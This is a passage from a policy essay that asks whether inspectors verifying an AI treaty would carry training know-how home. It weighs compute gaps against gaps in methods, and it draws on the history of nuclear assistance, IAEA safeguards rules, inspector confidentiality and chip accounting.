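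These lags describe finished models, and a state's lag in methods could be shorter or longer. Open-weight developers often work with less compute than their closed rivals, so some of the four-month lag may reflect a shortage of chips rather than weaker methods. But those developers do not publish everything they know, so a state that relies on fully documented methods could be further behind than they are. The table therefore also includes a 12-month lag. Its last column gives the lag in methods that would have the same effect as the 80-fold gap in compute, found by solving *g*^(*t*/12) = 80.

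| Yearly improvement in methods (*g*) | Worth of closing a 4-month lag | Worth of closing a 12-month lag | Lag worth an 80-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 times the compute | 3 times | 48 months |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 6 times | 29 months |
| 60 | 3.9 times | 60 times | 13 months |

If *g* is 3 or 6, methods matter much less than chips. A state in Switzerland's position that learned four months' worth of the leaders' secrets would still need 44 to 55 times as much compute as it used for Apertus to match the Grok 4 run. If *g* is 60, a year's worth of secrets would close most of the gap with Grok 4, and people who worry about inspectors teaching states to train models would have a strong case. At that rate, seven months' worth would close the gap with GPT-5, which is about 10-fold.

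The Apertus team's savings are in the lower part of this range. Needing 30–40% fewer tokens is equivalent to having 1.4 to 1.7 times the compute, about the same gain as closing a four-month lag when *g* is between 3 and 6. The team achieved this through papers and its own experiments, without inspecting anyone else's training.

That suggests one reason the table overstates what an inspector could add. The rate *g* covers all progress, including methods that researchers publish immediately and every state can use. Suppose a share *u* of the progress during the lag stays unpublished, measured so that the published and unpublished parts multiply to give the whole. The unpublished methods then account for a factor of *g*^(*ut*/12). If half of a year's progress is public, the 12-month figures of 3, 6 and 60 fall to 1.7, 2.4 and 7.7. An inspector would also see only some of the unpublished methods,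 and might misunderstand part of what they saw.

The highest estimates of *g* need an extra discount because they are high partly from counting distillation and better data. A state can distil a model it has access to without knowing how the developer trained it, and an inspector who learns that a company has excellent data still can't take the data home. For most of the unpublished methods an inspector could memorize, I expect a figure closer to the first two rows than to the last.

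A treaty could also lengthen the lag. It is four months now, while companies compete to release strong open-weight models. If a treaty stopped those releases, states outside the leading group would fall further behind, and what their inspectors learned would stay valuable for longer.

### Where knowledge could matter more than chips

Measuring the value of knowledge in compute makes sense only if more compute can make up for lacking that knowledge. In post-training, it probably can't. SmolLM3 has less than a twentieth of Apertus's parameters but beat it by 21 points at competition maths. SmolLM3's better recipe was public, and the Swiss team had not used one like it. Frontier companies keep most of their recipes and reinforcement-learning environments secret, and a state that obtained them could apply them to a model it had already trained.

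New post-training methods may also need less compute than making a model bigger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training. Epoch thought that once OpenAI had learned how to scale up post-training, its next flagship model would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Until a company reaches that stage, though, a new post-training method can be very valuable and still take fairly little compute to copy.

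Kimi K2.5 is the hardest example to reconcile with the view that chips are the main barrier. Moonshot, a Chinese company, seems to have trained it with slightly less compute than Apertus took, and it scored about the same as Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok 4 came out. If better methods explained the whole difference in compute between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, *g* would be about 3,000, which is far above any serious estimate, so some of the difference must have other causes. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, Epoch's compute figure for Grok 4 could be well off, and benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model that its developer has tuned for similar tasks.

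Even so, Alps was big enough in early 2026 to train a model with as much compute as Kimi K2.5 used, but Switzerland lacked Moonshot's know-how. Matching the leading models would have been harder, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 154 on the index in December 2025. With good methods, a modest national supercomputer seems able to match last year's frontier, but matching the current frontier still takes far more chips.

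This matters for where a treaty sets its compute threshold. Shavit's worked examples used 10^25 operations, and Apertus and Kimi K2.5 both took fewer to train. Under such a rule, a state could, without conducting a forbidden run, use post-training secrets its inspectors had learned abroad. Lowering the threshold would help, but it would bring many more ordinary projects under inspection.

The cost of a training run's compute also leaves out the cost of finding the method. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, which is many times Epoch's estimate for the whole Grok 4 run. Most experiments fail, and someone who sees the final recipe doesn't have to pay for the failures. The Apertus team could have used this kind of help. Its 70-billion-parameter model improved less than expected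 near the end of training, and the researchers' main guess is that they had set the peak learning rate too low. Their schedule had left no time to test more values at full scale. An engineer who had seen a similar run elsewhere might have been able to warn them in a single sentence.

Finally, a state can learn the methods now and buy the chips later. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run cost less than half as much as a large cruise ship, an amount many governments could afford if export controls and the treaty allowed them to buy the hardware. The main problem with waiting is that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch, so a state that spent three years assembling enough chips to repeat the Grok 4 run could find the leaders using 125 times as much compute. By then other researchers would probably have published or replaced many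 of the methods its inspectors had learned. Skill at keeping thousands of chips working together may last longer, and the history of nuclear assistance gives some evidence on how long taught skills last. But if a treaty halted frontier training, it would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, because the leaders' compute would stop growing and secret methods would take longer to go out of date.

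## Nuclear assistance: did teaching civilian skills spread weapons?

For most of the nuclear age, states with nuclear technology have taught it to others. President Eisenhower began the practice in 1953 with Atoms for Peace, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made it part of a bargain in which countries that renounced nuclear weapons kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Thousands of scientists and engineers trained abroad on the understanding that they would build power stations rather than bombs. Teaching foreigners to inspect AI training would similarly rely on the hope that they would not use what they learned to train AI themselves.

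Opinion later turned against Atoms for Peace, as Jacques Hymans describes in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2011). Few people blamed it for the spread of weapons until India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and many more did after 1991, when Iraq's secret weapons project came to light. Political scientists have since tested this claim statistically and reached different conclusions.

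A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant chemically separates it from the used fuel. Enrichment raises the proportion of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Civilian power programmes can use both processes, so a state can acquire either without admitting to an interest in weapons.

### Counting agreements and counting plants

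In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. In a later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, based on data for 1945 to 2000, he stressed that the risk was greatest when an international crisis followed the help. He argues that trained people make a weapons programme cheaper, and so more tempting to a frightened government. He counts training scientists among the kinds of help that look harmless but still raise the risk.

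However, counting agreements is a crude way to measure help. An agreement that sends a few students abroad counts the same as one that builds a reactor, and many agreements cover people, equipment and material together. Even if Fuhrmann is right about cooperation as a whole, his count cannot isolate the effect of training.

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers only what he calls sensitive assistance, which means help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve states received it between 1945 and 2000. Kroenig estimated how much it raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year, allowing for wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances and type of government. Among all states, he found a 711% increase, or about eight times the risk. He repeated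 the estimate for states that had weapons programmes, and for a sample that matched recipients with similar states that had received none. The ranges in the last column follow from the standard errors he reports.

| States compared | Number of states | Multiple of yearly risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| States with a weapons programme | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
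| Matched sample | 48 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The ranges are wide because so few states have built the bomb. Only three of the twelve recipients (China, Israel and Pakistan) did so by 2000. Kroenig acknowledges that the effect is no longer statistically significant if any two of them are left out. North Korea, which also received sensitive assistance, tested a device in 2006. Japan, Brazil, Egypt and Taiwan received it too and did not build weapons. Domestic industry seems to matter more than help from abroad. States that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of building the bomb that other states had.

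Kroenig's definition excludes scientific exchanges and reactor construction, so his main result does not cover ordinary training. He tested help with reactors separately and found that states receiving it were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. He suggests that the NPT's bargain may be working. This conflicts with Fuhrmann, who lists research and power reactors among the risky kinds of help. Part of the explanation may be that Kroenig considered only whether a state had ever had foreign help with a reactor, which groups a country with one small research reactor with a country that had decades of cooperation.

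Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), studied aid from the IAEA itself. The agency's technical cooperation programme carries out projects that its members request, many of them in medicine and farming. Brown and Kaplow found that states which received aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, were more likely to move towards nuclear weapons. Of the three studies, this comes closest to examining teaching by an inspectorate, though the aid concerned nuclear technology rather than inspection. The study's main weakness is that members choose what to request, so a government already thinking about weapons can ask for the projects that would help it most.

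### Why help can look more dangerous than it is

The same problem affects all three studies. States that want weapons have more reason to seek help, and they may get weapons whether or not the help is useful.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 of 100 states want nuclear weapons, and half of those 20 get them, with or without foreign help. Sixteen of the 20 find help because they look hard for it, and 16 of the 80 states that do not want weapons also receive it. Then 8 of the 32 states with help end up armed (25%), compared with 2 of the 68 without it (about 3%). Help has no effect in this example, yet it appears to multiply the risk more than eightfold, roughly what Kroenig found.

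The way suppliers choose recipients makes the comparison even harder. Kroenig found in other work that states give sensitive help more readily to countries that share an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want the bomb.

His estimate for the 18 states with weapons programmes partly addresses this, since all of them wanted weapons to some degree. The matched sample compares states with similar wealth, rivalries and alliances, but no dataset measures how badly a government wants the bomb. Comparing recipients with all other states will also understate the effect of assistance if suppliers often turn away the states that most want weapons. Egypt, for example, asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive assistance, and both refused.

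It is still likely that enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and weapon designs helped some states to arm. Kroenig's case histories show how, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence that civilian training alone did so is much weaker.

### Why energy programmes rarely led to weapons

Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), accepts that a civilian programme makes a bomb technically easier, but argues that politics offsets much of this advantage. A country that builds power reactors buys equipment from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies more chances to see what it is doing, and it usually has to accept inspections. It also comes to depend on imports that other governments can cut off. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

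Suppliers have used this leverage. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought reprocessing or enrichment technology and said it was for energy. In every case the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the sales or tightening their conditions. Governments that worked in secret, with no energy programme to attract attention, sometimes met fewer obstacles. American intelligence noticed North Korea's plutonium reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, and took another two years to realise how large it was.

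Seventeen states sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Work on a power reactor had begun in only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) before they sought weapons, and only Argentina had one running by then. Another 28 states inherited power reactors or at least began building them, but never sought weapons.

These counts are less reassuring than they look, because 5 of the 33 states that began an energy programme without already pursuing weapons went on to pursue them (15%), compared with 12 of the roughly 160 other states (about 8%). The comparison doesn't adjust for wealth or for how many years each state had to start pursuing weapons, so it doesn't show that energy programmes cause weapons programmes. Miller's statistical analysis finds no significant difference between states with and without energy programmes in how likely they were to begin a weapons programme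 or, once they had one, to finish it. But with so few cases, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect.

Miller's definition of an energy programme also leaves out research reactors, where many scientists from newcomer states got their training.

### When help gets in the way

Some scholars think foreign help can slow a weapons programme down. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues this in *Stop Helping Me* (2013). His broader claim, according to his profile at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, is that every later nuclear power took longer to get the bomb than the Manhattan Project did because nuclear ideas and equipment are hard to move from one setting to another. Hymans argues that cooperation encouraged a brain drain in Yugoslavia, as able scientists found better opportunities abroad than in their own country's programme.

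In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans counts seventeen projects that had a firm political commitment to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten that began later did, even though the later ones could draw on far more published knowledge. This counts against the idea that bombs become steadily easier to build as nuclear knowledge spreads. It does not prove that assistance was harmful, because most of the later projects had weaker institutions, and they faced export controls and sanctions that earlier ones had mostly escaped.

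### India: people, equipment and material

India's first nuclear test is the best-known case of civilian help contributing to a weapon. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, CIRUS, for Trombay, near Bombay. The United States provided the heavy water that slowed the neutrons in the reactor's core. CIRUS started up in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect it.

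A reactor of this kind produces roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat it generates. At its full power of 40 megawatts, CIRUS could therefore make about 8 kilograms in 200 days. Kroenig notes that the IAEA assumes 8 kilograms is enough for a basic bomb. India did not need anyone to supply it with plutonium, because the reactor could produce about a bomb's worth every year.

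India still had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. In 1964 it opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay that used a chemical process the United States had made public in the 1950s. An American company helped with the plans. This plant separated the CIRUS plutonium used in the 1974 test.

The United States alone trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers between 1955 and 1974. The training covered running reactors and handling radioactive material, but not bomb design. Some of the most important people in India's nuclear programme owed little to Atoms for Peace. Homi Bhabha, who founded the programme, had studied at Cambridge before the Second World War, and Raja Ramanna, who led the team behind the 1974 device, took his doctorate in London in the 1940s.

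One episode comes close to an inspector's situation. In the winter of 1968–69 the physicist P. K. Iyengar toured the Soviet research centre at Dubna and saw a plutonium-fuelled reactor that produced short pulses of fast neutrons. He returned to India and set about building something similar. Purnima started up in 1972 and gave Indian physicists practice with fast chain reactions in plutonium, which they needed to understand to design a bomb. Iyengar learned something valuable from the visit, but he was already an expert, and his colleagues spent three years turning the idea into a reactor.

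In India, people, equipment and material mattered in combination. CIRUS was the country's only large source of plutonium free of inspections, so the trained scientists could hardly have tested a device in 1974 without it. India also needed those scientists to separate the plutonium and design the device. How much training helped therefore depended on what else the country had, which an average across all countries would hide even if someone could calculate it.

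India also offers some evidence on how long taught skills last. The test came fourteen years after CIRUS started up, and people who had trained in the 1950s still had useful skills by then. However, they had spent those years working in Indian laboratories. A trainee who went home to a desk job would probably have forgotten a good deal.

French help to Israel was less ambiguous because it included weapons work. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. According to Kroenig, France then built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, transferred a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists in France and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. The observers probably learned something from the tests, but France gave so much other help that nobody can tell how much that mattered.

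### Learning by watching and learning by doing

How much an observer can pick up depends on how much of the skill is tacit. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that much of bomb design is tacit. They interviewed designers from American weapons laboratories, who said they relied on judgement as well as theory and computer models. A designer had to decide how far a new weapon could safely depart from one that had already worked, and learned to do this over years of working with senior colleagues and seeing how designs performed in tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everyone stopped designing and testing, the skill could die out with the people who had it. Nuclear weapons would then be partly "uninvented", and a later generation would have to relearn much of the craft.

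Britain's experience seems to fit, but it is weak evidence about how hard the bomb was to design. British scientists worked on the bomb at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain took nearly six years to test one after deciding in January 1947 to build its own. Much of that time was spent building reactors and producing plutonium.

An American experiment gives some reason to doubt that a first bomb needs much tacit knowledge. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They came up with a plutonium weapon that experts considered credible. They never had to build it, and instead of running tests, they described them to the laboratory's experienced staff, who told them what the results would have been. The experiment suggests that a competent physicist can work out a crude design on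 paper, but it doesn't show that he could produce plutonium, machine it and make the device work, or design the compact modern weapons that MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees worked on.

Tacit knowledge is important in running a plant. Kroenig reports that when China helped Pakistan with uranium enrichment in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. Pakistani engineers could work beside people who had already made the mistakes. Someone who only watches sees what experienced engineers decide but gets no practice in making those decisions and dealing with the results, so an observer should learn less per hour than a trainee. The exception is an expert such as Iyengar, who may only need to see that an approach works.

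### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measured the effect of teaching people to inspect. Fuhrmann counted agreements, Kroenig counted sensitive transfers, Brown and Kaplow studied technical aid, and Miller studied power reactors. A study of inspection would need to compare states whose nationals had served as inspectors with similar states whose nationals had not, and trace what the former inspectors did next. The selection problem would also arise, because a government curious about enrichment would have a reason to nominate its people to inspect enrichment plants.

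We therefore cannot use the nuclear record to estimate how much uplift a state would get from having its nationals inspect AI training. The record is still mildly reassuring, because years of deliberate instruction in building and running reactors did not reliably lead states to weapons, and a course in inspection would probably teach less about building anything. But most of the nuclear trainees went home to countries that had no uninspected source of plutonium, and suppliers could threaten to cut off fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI is control over chips. If that control failed, the nuclear record would be a poor guide to how much the inspectors' knowledge would help a state.

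The reassurance also applies better to some inspectors than to others. An inspector who counts chips is mostly watching. An analyst who works out why a replayed segment does not match the declared result is practising part of the job of training a model. That analyst is more like the engineers who learned beside the Chinese technicians in Pakistan than like the observers at a French test.

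## The IAEA: what inspectors may see and who receives it

Nobody has measured what knowledge nuclear inspectors bring back to their own countries, but the IAEA has had to write rules about it. In the 1950s, states that exported reactors sent their own officials to check how buyers used them, and samples went to a laboratory in the exporting country. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the exporters handed this work over to the IAEA, which began applying its own system in 1962 in Japan, Finland, the Congo and the United States. From then on, inspectors reported to an international secretariat instead of a foreign government. The agency's checks, called "safeguards", are meant to detect a state turning material from civilian plants into weapons.

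### What the standard agreement allows

Most states without nuclear weapons have accepted a standard safeguards agreement, based on a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. Many have also accepted the Additional Protocol, or INFCIRC/540, which the IAEA approved in 1997 after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints both.

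Under the standard agreement, the agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It may not pass what it learns to any state, except that it can give its Board of Governors specific details when the agency's work requires it. A state can also keep its most sensitive design information within its borders, where agency staff must go to read it and cannot take a copy. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets plant owners ask for this treatment if they identify the document and give their reasons.

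If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask the agency to draw a separate accounting boundary around it. Inspectors then measure the material going in and coming out, without having to watch the step itself.

On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" and look at the plant's records, and the state can send its own officials with them. They may not operate the plant or direct its staff. This rule is meant to avoid accidents and disruption, but it also stops inspectors from learning to run a plant by doing it.

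A state can refuse an inspector. The Director General sends the state the person's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that has not replied after three months is taken to have consented. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. A state can also withdraw its acceptance later, as Iran did in September 2023 for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, who were among the people most likely to notice if something had changed.

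All these rules protect the inspected state. If its government doesn't mind an inspector from a third country learning how a process works, the standard agreement doesn't stop it from showing the inspector.

### Managed access, on request

The Additional Protocol opened many more places to inspectors, sometimes at two hours' notice or less, so its negotiators had to decide what a host could hide. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the talks from the committee's records. The secretariat's first draft had no article on managed access. Under the final Article 7, a state can request managed access to prevent the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets.

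Germany, with uranium centrifuges in mind, proposed proliferation as a ground for withholding details from inspectors. The committee rejected "national security" and "classified information" as grounds because they were too vague. The Netherlands pointed out that a state could label whatever it wanted as classified. The host decides which details fall into a permitted category, but the agency decides what its inspectors still need to do. Greece wanted the text to include this second point, but the chairman thought that unnecessary because everyone already understood it.

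Germany also argued that managed access should be mandatory. The secretariat replied that it would be inappropriate to insist on this, and the final text leaves the choice to the host. This is a serious gap if the aim is to keep capability from spreading, because a host has little reason to hide what every advanced state already knows. An AI treaty could adopt Germany's idea by requiring hosts to hide certain kinds of information from inspectors, even if they don't mind showing it.

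### One drum of uranium, from the plant to the Board

The operator of a factory that makes reactor fuel weighs a drum of uranium powder, measures its enrichment and enters both in the plant's accounts. If the drum came from abroad, the state reports this to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. Inspectors later check the records, weigh some of the drums themselves and take samples. The samples usually go to the laboratory under a code so that the analysts don't know where they came from.

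Once a year or so, the plant takes stock of everything it holds. The IAEA then works out

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose the factory began with 40,000 kg of uranium, received 200,000 kg, shipped 195,000 kg and found 44,970 kg at the stocktake. It should have had 45,000 kg, so 30 kg is missing. At 4% enrichment, those 30 kg contain 1.2 kg of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA's benchmark for a bomb's worth of uranium at this enrichment is 75 kg of uranium-235. The analysts also ask whether errors in weighing and sampling could explain the gap, and in a plant of this size they easily could.

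| Who | What they learn about the drum |
|---|---|
| Plant operator | Everything, including how the plant processes the powder |
| National authority | Its entry in the accounts |
| Inspectors | The records, their own measurements and whatever they see on the way |
| Laboratory analysts | The composition of a coded sample |
| Secretariat staff in Vienna | The reports and measurements, if their duties require them |
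| Inspected state | The inspection results and the agency's conclusion for that part of the plant |
| Board of Governors (35 states) | Normally only a conclusion about the state |
| The public | A published summary of the conclusions |

The summary contains very little. For 2024 the agency concluded that safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan "remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The yearly report to the Board is fuller, but Rosenthal and colleagues note that it omits the results of Additional Protocol inspections for individual states. For 2007 the secretariat concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 47 of the 82 states with both agreements. For the other 35 it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

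When a state is in good standing, the IAEA comes close to keeping inspection data entirely within its secretariat. Member states accept its finding about the fuel factory without seeing the weight of any drum. This protection is weakest when a state is under suspicion, which is also when other governments most want the information. The Director General may then send the Board a detailed report, because its members have to decide what to do.

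### What inspectors take home

Most of the IAEA's professional staff have three-year contracts, which the agency can extend, normally to a total of seven years, though it keeps some specialists longer. The policy brings in new staff from many member states and sends them back trained. If all 280 inspectors the agency had in 2021 served seven years, about 40 would leave every year, compared with 14 if they served 20 years.

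IAEA staff remain bound to secrecy after they leave the agency. They may not give any person or government unpublished information they learned through their position, unless their duties require it or the Director General agrees. When they leave, they declare that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise not to disclose or profit from what they know. Iran set out these rules in a complaint about how the agency enforces them, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

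The promise of confidentiality is difficult to enforce. During the talks on the Additional Protocol, Brazil's delegate pointed out that it would be hard to prosecute someone who broke confidentiality after leaving the agency. Germany wanted every member to treat a breach by an agency employee as a violation of that member's own secrecy laws, and South Korea proposed an independent commission to oversee the system. Article 15 includes neither proposal. It requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" with rules on handling information, conditions of employment and procedures for breaches, and it leaves the details to the secretariat and the Board.

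Better enforcement would still restrict only the information a former inspector discloses, such as the layout of a plant. He would keep the engineering skill he gained over seven years. He will have seen which measurements operators trust, how they trace a loss and what a well-run plant looks like. If his government later asks him to help run a plant, he can use all of this without disclosing anything confidential.

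### Did Iraq learn from its own people?

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s, wrote that Iraq's weapons programme benefited from Iraqis who had worked for the IAEA or dealt with it, because they knew how its inspectors operated. Hamza is unreliable on some matters. His claims before the 2003 war that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme were wrong, and other Iraqi scientists have said that he exaggerated his own role.

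The claim is still plausible in general terms. Iraq was a long-standing member of the agency, and a government that wants to deceive inspectors will naturally ask anyone who has been an inspector. How much Iraq gained is unclear, since anyone could read in the public model agreement that routine inspections concentrated on material the state had declared.

Iraq is supposed to have learned how inspection worked. That knowledge could have made cheating easier, though it would not have helped Iraq design a bomb. The same could happen with AI. Shavit wanted verifiers to keep some of their tests for forged training records secret, and inspectors would still know those tests after going home. An inspectorate can limit this damage by changing its tests, but it can't make a former inspector forget how to train a model.

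### When nationality decides who may look

Ordinary inspectors see nothing of weapon design, because civilian plants contain no weapons. The standard agreement also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The agency must agree to the arrangements, but these may not involve any classified knowledge of the military activity.

In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors could not avoid seeing weapons information. The UN Security Council had told the IAEA to find and dismantle the country's nuclear programme, and in September 1991 inspectors in Baghdad seized documents on bomb design. The agency turned to specialists from the nuclear-weapon states (under the NPT, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) for help with such material. These specialists already knew how to design a bomb, so they could learn little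 from Iraq's documents.

The same line divided governments in December 2002, when Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its past weapons programmes. The five permanent members of the Security Council, who are also the five nuclear-weapon states, received the full text. The ten elected members, who also had to vote on Iraq, received a version with sensitive technical passages removed, and some of them complained.

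Libya is the clearest case of an inspectorate handling a bomb design. When it renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, it had documents on weapon design and manufacture that had arrived in late 2001 or early 2002. Libya told the IAEA that it had never tried to assess them. It had given copies to Britain and the United States before the agency's visit that December, according to the Acronym Institute. CBS News' *Libya Gives Up Nuclear Weapons Pix* quotes an IAEA spokesman saying that the agency had put the drawings under its own seal. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004), American and British specialists then shipped a box of documents, reportedly the blueprints, to the United States.

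The agency officials who examined the designs included Jacques Baute, from France, and Robert Kelley, from the United States, both of whom had worked on their own countries' weapons. A later IAEA report to the Board records that Libya had received documents on weapon design, but the Board did not receive the designs themselves.

Neither model agreement contains this nationality rule. The standard agreement only includes nationality among the facts a state learns about a proposed inspector. The practice follows from the NPT, which bars nuclear-weapon states from helping other states make a bomb and bars those states from seeking or receiving such help.

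The inspections do not seem to have spread the design any further, but inspectors were probably never the most likely channel. The smugglers who supplied Libya kept much of their information in electronic form, including some on weapon design, according to an IAEA (2008) report that The Independent quoted. Sealing one paper copy does not secure the others. Restricting who may look also means that everyone else has to trust what a few powerful states report, which is easier when the inspected state is Libya than when it is one of those powers.

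### Where the secretariat has failed to keep secrets

The worst failure involved a different body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which handled inspections of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles from 1991. UNSCOM relied on governments for intelligence, equipment and most of its experts, whom those governments continued to pay. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. American officials acknowledged helping the commission with intelligence but denied using the commission to undermine the Iraqi government. By then UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq, and they never returned. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose staff were UN employees.

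Confidentiality rules could not have prevented this, because the people and machines collecting the data also served a national government. A secretariat can keep data from member states only if it controls its own staff and equipment. The IAEA is better placed because its regular inspectors are its own employees, but it too depends on governments for intelligence. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, says that states often supply information on condition that the agency does not share it with the accused country. The agency can't independently verify such information, and the accused country can't fully answer it.

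Most leaks from the IAEA have been of its reports. In 2004 a diplomat read part of a report on Libya to journalists, according to Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over*. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) is marked "For official use only" but is available on a public website. Iran complained in 2005 that reports on its programme regularly reached the Western press before the Board met to discuss them.

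In a 2021 letter, which the IAEA circulated at Iran's request, Iran said that the agency posts reports on a website called GovAtom. More than 1,000 people across all member states had accounts there, about six per state, and some of them had already left their country's mission in Vienna. Iran wanted the agency to restrict the reports to the Board's members and to leave out details such as quantities of nuclear material in grams. It also asked for a confidentiality commission like the one at the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

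Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the IAEA had broken its duty to protect confidential information. Iran's complaint about the press is consistent with this if member states leaked the information. Confidentiality seems weakest when the secretariat passes information to governments. Limiting reports to the Board would reduce the number of readers, but secrecy would still depend on 35 governments.

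Iran's later accusations are more serious. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, about two weeks after a critical IAEA report, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, replied that the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb and that any decision to use force was political. Another attack came within days of a report in early 2026. Rauf told Gevorgyan that it is a mistake to conclude from the timing that the reports caused the attacks.

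These replies address the charge that the reports served as a pretext, but Iran also claims that leaked information helped its enemies. In September 2026 its state news agency, IRNA, reported the claim that earlier breaches of confidentiality at the IAEA had exposed information later used for sabotage (*Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026). Outsiders can hardly test this, because foreign intelligence services have watched Iran's plants for decades and could have given a saboteur the same information.

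Even if every accusation were true, a leaked figure for Iran's uranium stock would not teach anyone to enrich uranium. The danger is that the location of a plant and the number of machines in it can help someone who wants to destroy it. Similarly, the addresses of data centres and the number of chips in each would not help anyone train an AI model, but they may need as much protection as the training methods.

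### Is counting chips like weighing uranium?

The core of safeguards is material accountancy, the IAEA's term for checking stocks and flows of nuclear material. Inspectors learn to weigh and sample the material, estimate measurement errors, and account for 30 kg of missing powder. To build a bomb, a state also has to shape the metal, surround it with explosives and set them off at the right moment, and inspectors can't learn how to do that from anything in a fuel factory.

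Chips are an ingredient too, and inspectors would learn as little about how to train a model by counting them. Chips are also easier to track than uranium. Every weighing of uranium powder has some error, and in a large plant the errors add up, whereas chips are separate objects with serial numbers. At the speed that Epoch AI assumes for the Grok 4 run, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 560 H100 chips a year. If 560 chips were missing from a company's list of 100,000, inspectors who asked to see about 530 chips, picked at random by serial number, would have a 95% chance of asking for at least one that was gone. They would need to read serial numbers and have some training in spotting fakes.

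A count of chips, like a count of uranium, covers only what is on the list. Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 showed how much a state could do with undeclared material and plants. A chip registry would therefore have to draw on manufacturers' sales records as well as owners' declarations.

The comparison fails because the two kinds of cheating leave different evidence. A careful stocktake can reveal that a state has taken uranium for a bomb, but a chip used in a forbidden training run stays in its rack. A closer nuclear parallel is the misuse of a declared reactor. Carlson and colleagues give the example of a state that puts undeclared uranium in or around the core to make plutonium. All the declared fuel is still there, so inspectors have to find out how the reactor has been used.

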